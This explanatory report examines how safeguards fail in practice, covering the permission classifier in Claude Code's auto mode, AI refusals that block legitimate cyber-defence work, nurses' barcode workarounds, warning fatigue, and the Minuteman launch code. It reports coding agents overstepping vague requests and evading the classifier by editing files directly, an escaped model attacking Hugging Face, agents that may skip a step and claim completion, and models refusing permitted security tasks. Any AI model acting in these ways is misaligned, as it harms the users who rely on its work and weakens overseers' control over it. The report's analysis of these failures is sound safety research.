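Even with both stages, about five in six blocks are mistakes. The classifier makes few errors on harmless actions, but there are 999 of them for every dangerous one. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct, compared with only 2% if it were one in 10,000. An agent that behaves better therefore makes its safeguard look worse, because nearly every block a user sees is a mistake.

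In the table, the slower review prevents about 8,090 false blocks but lets through about ten more dangerous actions, which is roughly 780 false blocks avoided for each extra miss. If a false block wastes one minute, the slower review saves about 13 hours of work for each additional dangerous action it allows. That is a good trade if the typical dangerous action overwrites a file that someone can restore in an hour, but a terrible one if it wipes a customer database. A team could reasonably use both stages for ordinary programming. For changes to live systems, it could use only the quick check and have a person review the blocked actions.

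### Why another test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, published in April 2026 by Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, reports a much less favourable result. The researchers built AmPermBench, a test of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the request leaves open exactly what the agent should change, how much it may affect or how risky the job is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

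Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different work. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary sessions, and most were presumably clear enough for someone to notice that the agent had overstepped. AmPermBench concentrates on vague requests, where Anthropic had found its classifier weakest because it is hard to decide what the user agreed to. If a fifth of a team's dangerous actions came from requests like these and the rest resembled Anthropic's sample, the classifier would miss about 30% of them overall.

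The other reason for the high figure is that the classifier never checked 36.8% of the actions, because they were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows automatically. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often edited the underlying files directly and got the same result. This happened most in jobs that involved clearing out old build files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions.

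The result therefore combines two separate problems, coverage and catch rate. Coverage is the share of real use in which the safeguard is switched on and applied, and the catch rate is the share of dangerous actions it stops among those it checks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a digest of the paper, gives counts that imply 91 of the 142 dangerous actions reached the classifier, which stopped 27 of them. Coverage of the dangerous actions was thus 64% and the catch rate 30%, and multiplying the two gives the 19% that auto mode stopped. Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36%, because those edits never reached it.

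Auto mode also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions that reached the classifier, about 80 times Anthropic's rate, so leniency doesn't explain why it missed so many dangerous ones. Making it stricter or looser would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Clearer requests would help reduce both, as would an agent that asked the user which branches to delete before deleting any.

The same counts show why the share of blocks that are correct is a poor measure of a safeguard. In AmPermBench, 27 of 49 blocks (55%) were correct, compared with 17% in the calculation above. The classifier performed far worse on this test, but more than half of the actions in it were dangerous, so a block was more likely to be correct by chance.

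AmPermBench has weaknesses too. According to BestHub, an AI model labelled the actions as safe or dangerous, with some checking by people, and reasonable people may disagree about what an ambiguous request authorised. Ji and colleagues have no competing product to sell, but an alarming figure helps a paper get noticed.

Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the test, giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In a study Anthropic published in August, the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic had engaged, tested it against synthetic attacks before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But planted commands and deliberate attacks are usually more blatant than an agent's overreach on a vague request,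 so neither result shows how far the 81% has fallen.

Anthropic did not publish a new false-block rate with these figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether the classifier has become better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones or has simply become stricter. In Apollo's retest on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. That is a clear improvement in safety, but it is unknown how much harmless work the new version blocks.

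The gap in coverage was still there in the autumn. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares automated approvers for coding agents, tested a later version of Claude Code and found that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skipped the classifier. Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so more people depend on the classifier.

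### What refusals cost cyber defenders

A blocked coding agent can usually find another way to do its task. In a security emergency, a block can do much more harm, and some defenders complain that this is already happening. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, uses the title phrase for the work defenders lose when an AI model refuses a legitimate security task. If the model won't explain a piece of hostile code, an analyst has to analyze it by hand while the intruder carries on.

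Bianco's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed its safeguards. Hugging Face describes the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and tried leading commercial models first. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and hostile code. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The security team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers.

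It is hard to say how much the refusals slowed the work. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face does not say how long the delay lasted, and it says that its AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The switch also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face's business involves downloadable models, so it could switch quickly. As Bianco points out, most companies could not, and for them the same refusal might mean days of manual work.

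Both companies have something to gain from the story. Cisco sells security products and incident-response services, and Hugging Face's business depends on openly available models. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed restricting such models on safety grounds. The refusals are still believable, because the disclosure also describes embarrassing failures in Hugging Face's security and states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

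David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. This argument has some force when an attacker can download an unrestricted model that is just as good, because refusing the request on an American model then prevents little harm, while defenders still lose the help. The argument is weaker when the restricted model is better at hacking than anything an attacker could download. A month earlier, Forlini reports, the administration had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks, so Anthropic faced pressure over misses in June and then over false blocks in July.

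Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often defenders run into refusals in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse hostile code, 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident, and no requests about analysing logs.

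Measuring lost work by type of task can mislead. The last figure is for log analysis, which the commercial models refused to do for Hugging Face. The contents of the log seem to have mattered more than the type of task. In the competition, models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

Models refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement that the work was authorised, but only 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues reworded the same requests to leave it out. One likely reason is that attackers also claim to be authorised, and a model cannot check. Providers can avoid this problem by vetting defenders in advance, so that permission does not depend on what someone types during an attack.

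Refusals also compound when an AI agent has to complete several steps by itself. At the refusal rates in the study, an agent that needed help with both analysing hostile code and hardening a system would complete both only about 37% of the time, assuming the refusals were independent. A person who is refused can reword the request or do the job by hand, but an agent may skip the step and report that it has finished.

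These rates are a poor guide for choosing a model today, because Campbell and colleagues published in March 2026 but tested models from 2024. They also work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, and they counted vague answers as refusals. Because the competition supplied no malicious requests, the study cannot show how much harm the refusals might have prevented. Its method is more useful than its rates, because a security team could apply it to the models it is considering. The team could run a sample of its own past work through each model, including real hostile code, and record what the model refuses and how long it takes to do that work another way.

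Bianco advises security teams to monitor refusal rates, which would capture much of this lost work but would miss people who have stopped asking. Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code, so Krell still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work. Krell loses whatever the newer models do better, and their refusal rates don't include that loss.

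## Predicting when operators will work around a safeguard

A workaround is anything an operator does to get the job done without the safeguard acting as intended, such as Krell's return to an older model. Most workarounds are ordinary acts rather than hacking, such as approving a request without reading it, moving the task to another tool or skipping a check that nobody is watching. Operators usually mean well, so their behaviour depends mostly on the conditions they work in, which a designer can examine in advance. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from hospitals.

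### Barcode scanning in five hospitals

In hospitals with barcode scanning, a nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband before giving a medicine, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used such systems between 2003 and 2006 at a 470-bed hospital in the American Midwest and four East Coast hospitals with 929 beds in total. The team watched nurses at work, interviewed 29 of them, as well as pharmacists and managers, and sat in on staff meetings. They also helped one hospital list the ways its process could fail, and they reviewed a month of computer logs from the East Coast hospitals.

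They found 15 types of workaround. Seven skipped a step, such as scanning the drug but not the patient. One put the steps in the wrong order: the nurse recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven changed a step or added one, such as scanning a spare copy of a patient's barcode instead of the wristband. The team identified 31 probable causes of these workarounds.

| Kind of cause | Number | Example |
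|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The computer cart does not fit in the patient's room |
| Task | 3 | Scanning is slower than another way of doing the job |
| Organisation | 12 | The pharmacy sends a different tablet size from the one ordered |
| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep |
| Surroundings | 3 | The room has no wireless signal |

Technology and organisation each contributed to all 15 types of workaround. Some drug barcodes wouldn't scan because staff had covered them with a label reminding nurses to scan.

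In the logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of 307,698 medications and 4.2% of 142,203 patient checks. In an override, the nurse recorded the medicine as given without a matching scan. In 77% of the medication overrides, the nurse reported that the barcode would not scan but did not say why, and in another 16% the drug had no readable barcode. Nurses reported that scanning was slower or harder than another method in only 47 of about 37,800 overrides.

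These reasons may understate how much convenience mattered, because nurses typed them into a system that their managers could read, and few people would choose to write "this was quicker". Koppel and colleagues warn that overrides do not measure how often workarounds happen. A nurse can scan a spare barcode without recording an override, and a torn label can force a nurse to override the system through no fault of their own.

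The scanners did catch mistakes. Over a later year, alerts at the East Coast hospitals apparently led staff to change what they were doing 23,828 times, or about 2,000 times a month. That is roughly one corrected action for every 19 overrides in the month when overrides were counted. A nurse would therefore learn from experience that a failed scan usually meant a bad label rather than the wrong drug.

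The study did not count patients harmed, and some workarounds may have helped patients, for example by letting one sleep. The equipment is 20 years old, but *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, still found slow multistep procedures, faulty barcodes and a poor fit with clinical work. It also found that some hospitals saved time compared with paper records.

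Anyone could have found many of these causes before a nurse broke a rule, for example by measuring whether the cart fit in the room. Koppel and colleagues argue that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. A designer can test this by timing how long each takes.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

Even a safeguard that takes one click can fail through habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured this over three weeks with 102 students, who installed and ranked apps on their own Android phones. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos. They had passed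 a quiz on the four permissions, thought the app store was unconnected to the researchers, and knew they could lose course credit for recommending too many dangerous apps.

At first the students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. A day without warnings restored some of the lost attention, but not enough to stop the decline.

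The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, and more than a third of them listed a forbidden permission. A developer who uses a coding agent may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions, so the developer's attention probably fades faster.

According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, but when the agent presented a plan for approval, they rejected it 39% of the time. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9% of actions. The two rates also don't measure the same thing, since users may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the difference suggests that people exercise judgement when a request gives them something substantial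 to judge.

To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

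Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They stopped only 5% of the commands it missed, well below their average for the whole set.

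People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and tiredness may explain part of the drop.

However, habituation during the session cannot explain the 17%, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit from other work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about a project that was not theirs. The students in the phone experiment started at 87%, but they only had to look for four named permissions to refuse, which is much easier than judging whether a command is safe.

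The test environment makes it hard to say how developers behave on their own projects. With a customer database at stake, they might read more carefully, or they might trust an agent that had worked well for months. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the results a week before making auto mode the default on several plans. A tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers stopped.

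Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm (7 or above on the company's severity scale) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who goes back to checking every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious harm partly because more of them involve live systems.

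### The limited effort people will spend

People also avoid safeguards they are aware of. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees weighed the drawbacks of complying, for themselves and for the company, against the benefits. The researchers concluded that managers should treat compliance like a financial budget, because people will put only so much effort into it.

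Sasse adds in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the effort people perceive matters more than the effort a manager could measure, and that the load builds up across tasks. One example is a worker who spends 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. A new five-second approval may be one demand too many for that worker, even though it looks trivial to the team that designed it. The team would need to add up everything the company's security rules already require of the same person.

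Some people respond by doing less work. Sasse mentions employees who stop answering email from home, refuse a company laptop or avoid working with outside organisations. None of them breaks a rule, so a search for violations would miss the problem.

The seventeen interviews help explain why Claude Code's users went to some trouble to avoid permission prompts, though they cannot establish how large the budget is or how many prompts will exhaust it. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. At some point, 62% of users had turned the checks off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

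A larger interview study suggests that people who avoid a safeguard often care about the risk. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. The same group had earlier found three reasons why employees broke the rules: they did not know about the risk or the rule, compliance took too much time, or the required procedure did not work.

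Security-minded employees who felt unable to follow the official rule often devised their own substitute, which managers usually didn't see. Kirlappos and colleagues call this "shadow security". It may protect less well than the official policy would in theory, but better than ignoring the risk. The study probably overstates slightly how careful the workforce was, because participants volunteered through a company newsletter and careless employees had less reason to do so.

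The same thing happened with coding agents at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. Engineers hated approving every action, but the company considered it too dangerous to run the agents without checks. Vorwerck reports that a staff engineer, Kai Zhou, began building a tool that sent each proposed action to a small AI model, which approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and referred sensitive ones to a person. Zhou abandoned the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

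Kirlappos and colleagues argue that a manager who finds such a tool should learn from it rather than treat it as a breach of policy, because it shows where the official safeguard is too demanding and what a conscientious employee thinks would be enough. They doubt that punishment would work when violations are widespread, because a company would have to discipline more people than it could manage. Extra training can also backfire if employees see it as more time lost to security.

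Safeguards fared better when they took little effort or came with something employees already had to do, which nineteen of the interviewees gave as a reason for behaving securely. One described an office where employees would no longer have fixed desks and would have to clear away their papers each evening because someone else might sit there the next day.

### Drift under workload and cost pressure

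An organisation can gradually abandon a safeguard without anyone deciding to. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained this by picturing work as an area with three boundaries, which mark where the company fails financially, where the workload becomes unacceptable, and where the work stops being safe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the financial boundary, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary. People try small variations every day, and the ones that save time or money tend to become normal practice.

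Having several layers of defence can hide the drift. If one layer lapses while the others hold, nothing visible happens, so the person who skipped a check sees no reason to resume it. The safety of that shortcut depends on which other defences people elsewhere have already let lapse. Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a British ferry at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, load, passenger numbers, schedule and crew working patterns. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and would have struggled to see how the decisions combined.

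A team using a coding agent could drift in the same way. Suppose the team has a classifier to catch dangerous actions, a sandbox, and a rule that a developer reviews every change. The developer starts skimming because the classifier seems reliable. Someone else then opens the sandbox to the network to finish an urgent job, assuming that the developer still reads the changes. Nothing goes wrong, so both shortcuts become routine. If the classifier then misses a dangerous action, no other safeguard is left to stop it.

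The share of Claude Code users with a rule approving shell commands in advance was growing by about one percentage point a week. This is consistent with drift, but the share would also rise if users were staying longer and so had more time to write a rule.

Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would solve the problem, because people adapt to it. If developers give their agents riskier jobs because a classifier has improved, some of the added safety is lost. Safety campaigns help, but only while they continue. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it. For a coding agent, that might mean showing the developer, before a command runs, which live systems it would reach.

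The model predicts the direction of drift better than its speed. Rasmussen drew on investigations of major accidents, which leave out organisations that faced the same pressure and stayed safe.

War creates much stronger pressure to keep up the pace. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The sources also described pressure to produce more targets.

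The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation found that Israel had severely weakened its safeguards for civilians and used flawed methods to find targets. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of October 2023, but said its forces followed the law.

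If the officers' account is right, the check could have prevented few mistakes even if they had done it perfectly, because confirming that a target is a man doesn't show whether he is a militant. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour, so requiring human approval would barely have slowed the process.

### A substitute within reach

Operators who are fed up with a safeguard are more likely to switch tools if another can do the job, and cyber defenders increasingly have that option. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported in September that security companies were designing products to move work to another AI model when the first one refuses. In July, fifteen companies formed the Agentic SOC Alliance, named after the security operations centres where defenders monitor networks. The alliance has proposed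 a common design that keeps a customer's security data and rules separate from the AI model, which makes the model easy to replace.

Some companies have had the same problem as Hugging Face. ExtraHop, which sells threat-detection software, ran a lab exercise in which AI agents had to investigate an attack that exploited a known Windows flaw. Many models refused to help at first, and one major model refused throughout. Greg Clark, ExtraHop's chief executive, told TechTarget that attackers switch to whichever model gives them an edge and that defenders need the same freedom.

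A security company might want several models even if none of them ever refused. In tests by one such company, Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models found surprisingly different ones. The companies in the article also have products to sell, and the article gives no figure for how much work has moved because of refusals.

Hugging Face's staff had to switch models themselves after a refusal, but a product that switches automatically removes that effort. If another model accepts the task and can do it well enough, the work continues, and the provider that refused can no longer monitor it. Refusals have more effect on tasks that only the strictest providers' models can do.

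Before tightening a safeguard, a provider can check whether customers are likely to work around it by switching to a competing model. It can sample legitimate tasks that the new version would block, test whether competing models complete them, and estimate how long a customer would need to switch. If competing models complete the tasks and switching takes a few minutes, the provider should expect to lose much of that work.

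### Coverage and catch rate together

A safeguard protects people only when it is in use and also catches the danger:

protection = coverage × catch rate

A safeguard's protection is the share of all dangerous actions that it stops. Installing it everywhere does not guarantee that this share is high. A coded lock adds little if everyone knows the code, which is why the reported all-zero launch code for American Minuteman missiles became notorious.

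Suppose that 75% of Claude Code sessions use a classifier with an 89% catch rate. The catch rate across all sessions is then 0.75 × 0.89, or about 67%. Both inputs come from Anthropic's data, but the result is only an illustration, because the 89% applies only to planted commands and the share of sessions using the classifier could differ from 75%. Users who turned checks off at the start of the other quarter of sessions were avoiding permission prompts, and many of them might accept a classifier that interrupts them less.

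If a stricter version catches 95% and coverage stays at 75%, protection rises to 71%. But a stricter safeguard usually blocks more legitimate work too, which gives people a reason to work around it.

| Share of use that avoids the safeguard | Protection at 89% catch rate | Protection at 95% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 95% |
| 10% | 80% | 86% |
| 25% | 67% | 71% |
| 30% | 62% | 66.5% |
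| 40% | 53% | 57% |

The stricter version protects more at every level of coverage in the table, but tightening a safeguard can also reduce its coverage. To match the original 67%, the stricter version needs coverage of at least 0.6675 ÷ 0.95, or about 70%. A rise in avoidance from 25% to about 30% of use would therefore cancel the improvement, and any further rise would make the stricter version less protective than the one it replaced.

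Anthropic faced this kind of choice with its two-stage classifier. The quick check alone caught about 93% of overeager actions, against 83% for the full pipeline, but it blocked far more harmless work. If everyone used the full pipeline, the quick check alone would have to cover about 89% of use to catch as many overeager actions. Its false blocks could easily drive away more than 11% of use, so Anthropic may have gained protection by accepting a lower catch rate. Randomly assigning developers to each version and counting how many turned it off would settle the question, but nobody has published such an experiment.

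The formula also treats people who avoid the classifier as having no protection. If that 25% instead review every command by hand and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, total protection rises from 67% to about 70%. A home-made safeguard like Zhou's might add more. Before forbidding such substitutes, a company should consider what people would use instead.

People who leave may well be more dangerous than those who stay, which the calculation so far does not account for. Those who intend harm have the strongest reason to turn a safeguard off, but someone who works on live databases or studies hostile code also has more reason to do so than someone who edits web pages, because their work triggers it more often.

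If the 25% of sessions outside the safeguard are three times as likely as the rest to contain a dangerous action, they account for half of all dangerous actions (25 × 3 = 75 × 1). The safeguard still covers 75% of sessions but only 50% of dangerous actions, so protection falls from 67% to about 45%. The stricter version also loses its advantage sooner, once about 27% of sessions avoid it.

The opposite can happen too. The Gusto engineer leaves auto mode to check sensitive work more closely, and Vorwerck reports that Zhou returns to manual review before an agent comments on a colleague's code. If people turn off a classifier mainly for trivial jobs, the sessions without it might be only a third as risky as the rest. The classifier would then cover 90% of all dangerous actions and stop about 80% of the total. A company that knows only that a quarter of its sessions run without the classifier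 cannot tell whether it is stopping 45% of dangerous actions or 80%.

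## The Minuteman launch code, a lock that did not lock

Minuteman, the main American land-based nuclear missile force, seems to have had a coded lock that its crews could open without anyone's permission. A crew had to unlock, or "enable", its missiles before firing them. A former launch officer says the code was eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force denies this.

### Why the first coded locks went to Europe

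American engineers developed coded locks because allied forces had physical access to some American nuclear weapons. In December 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A Columbia University history of the locks quotes an account of the visit that describes the exact details as hazy. In that account, the visitors saw allied aircraft in Germany and Turkey ready for take-off, with working American nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

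Agnew already knew of a device that could do better. According to Stevens, two Sandia engineers had briefed him on a new electromechanical switch that they intended as a safety device. Many warheads stay unarmed until they sense the conditions of a real flight, but a demolition charge never flies, so this switch would require a distinctive series of electrical pulses instead. Agnew realised that the same switch could control who used a weapon if higher authority kept the series secret. The engineers called it a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive", which Stevens considers a subtle but critical sign of the quarrel between civilian and military interests. Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961, and some recommended against any lock because they judged ordinary security to be enough.

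On 6 June 1962, National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", whether American or allied forces held them. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which cost about $23 million and was due to be completed in August 1964. It covered every American weapon sent to Europe for NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters.

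None of the five options included missiles in the United States. The U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO locks top priority that March. In August, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on Minuteman locks until officials had considered a feasibility report. So Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, could not have broken Kennedy's order by leaving Minuteman unlocked. The usual accusation is that it violated the spirit of the order.

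Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or battle, and make a stolen weapon useless. He expected the available equipment to help most with the first and third. To be useless to a thief, a weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and that feature needed more development.

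Wiesner also saw that the lock's effect depended on who held the combination. Any level of command could keep it, and in an emergency it could be released to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the lock. Wiesner described this as a fallback that required a decision, but it appears to have been the permanent arrangement in the Minuteman force.

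### Why Strategic Air Command feared a lock

A lock on Minuteman offered the command very little, because the missiles stood in silos on American soil, where no foreign pilot could take off with one. The lock also risked making launches slower and less certain. In the National Park Service interview *Bruce Blair*, the former launch officer behind the zero-code story recalled that a crew could receive an order, decode it and fire its missiles in 60 seconds. Dialling in a code would take up some of that time.

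It would be much worse if the code never came. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describes once-secret studies that concluded a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Missiles from submarines off the coast could arrive in about six minutes. If a crew survived with working missiles but no code, that would be what Feaver called failing impotent.

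The fear that a lock would prevent a legitimate launch was reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against the lock than it seems. A crew needed a valid order before it could properly fire, and the same message could carry the code. Wiesner had already argued in 1962 that unlocking should be possible wherever commanders could send a "go" code. A lock would therefore prevent a legitimate launch mainly if the order arrived without a usable code, or if whoever had inherited the authority to give the order did not have one. Otherwise it would stop crews who had no order, as it was meant to.

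Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that the command worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. This is plausible, but he cited no document in which the command gave this as its reason.

### The evidence for the eight zeros

Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and later became a leading researcher on nuclear command and campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. In his 2004 column he wrote that Strategic Air Command had "quietly decided" to set the Minuteman locks to all zeros. He recalled that crews following the launch checklist had to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit.

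Blair's column opens with a conversation he had a month earlier with Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara said he had personally seen to it that Minuteman had these locks, which he regarded as essential to central control. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged", and demanded to know who had authorised it. Blair is the only source for the exchange, and McNamara was recalling events from some forty years earlier. If the account is right, McNamara got the locks he asked for but did not learn how the crews had set them until Blair told him.

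Blair (2015) later supported the story with passages from two Air Force technical manuals. The panel in the 1973 manual has eight thumbwheels, small numbered dials that a crew member turns by hand. A photograph shows all eight set to zero.

| | 1973 manual | 1978 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Setting "under normal conditions" | 00000000 | P7P7P7P7P7P7 |
| What the crew had to enter before enabling | Nothing | An unlock code |
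| How the crew then enabled the missiles | Turned a switch | Turned a switch |

These passages strongly support the central claim about the early 1970s, that a crew could enable its missiles without receiving a number from anyone. They provide weaker support for other parts of the story. The 1973 text comes from a manual first issued in 1969, so the evidence for most of the 1960s is Blair's statement that no earlier manual in the series mentioned unlock codes. The two manuals' designations are also for different models, Minuteman II and Minuteman III, which could explain some of the differences between them. Blair wrote that thousands of former crew members could confirm the zeros, but he named none, and the passages he quoted do not include the instruction to double-check the zeros.

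The military denied the story in January 2014, after press reports had led the House Armed Services Committee to ask about it. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the reply also explained that launching takes two separate processes, in which crews first enable the missile and two launch centres then command it to fire, using codes that are not stored in the centres.

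That describes the procedure after 1977 well enough. Blair objected that the Air Force had presented it as the procedure for all of the 1970s, with a picture of the newer panel, and had left out the change of equipment during the decade. The published denial and explanation include no manual or checklist from before 1977 that contradicts Blair's.

Both sides may have been telling the literal truth. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for the enable command. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), an account of crew duties across several decades, also describes a coded decoder in each missile. The zeros on the dials may therefore never have gone to the missile, and may only have allowed the panel to release a different code that it already held. A later panel did use two codes. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid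 Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* describes an unlock code that arrived with the launch order and a secure code in the panel. If the old panel was similar, the Air Force could correctly deny that eight zeros had ever enabled a missile, and Blair could correctly say that crews only needed to dial eight zeros.

Control of the weapons depended much more on whether a crew needed someone outside the launch centre to supply the code than on which digits were on the dials. The command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, is the best evidence on whether crews needed outside help. According to the history, preventing an unauthorised launch under a new staffing plan required the command to eliminate the centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre. The code had therefore almost certainly been kept there until then.

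Even an "independent" launch took two keys turned together and, in normal circumstances, the agreement of a second crew, so one officer could not start a war alone. But these checks relied on the crews refusing to act without an order, whereas a code kept elsewhere would have stopped them even if they agreed to fire.

### How Rivet Save made the lock real

The new staffing plan, Rivet Save, was meant to run the missile force with fewer people. Anderson and Barnett, two Air Force captains, describe the change in their thesis, *An Analysis of the Effects of the RIVET SAVE Modification*. Until July 1977, both officers in a launch centre had to stay awake. About five times a month, a crew spent 12 hours underground, rested above ground for 12 hours while another crew took over, and then spent 12 more hours underground. Under the new plan, one officer could sleep in the launch centre, so a single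 crew could stay underground for 24 hours, up to eight times a month.

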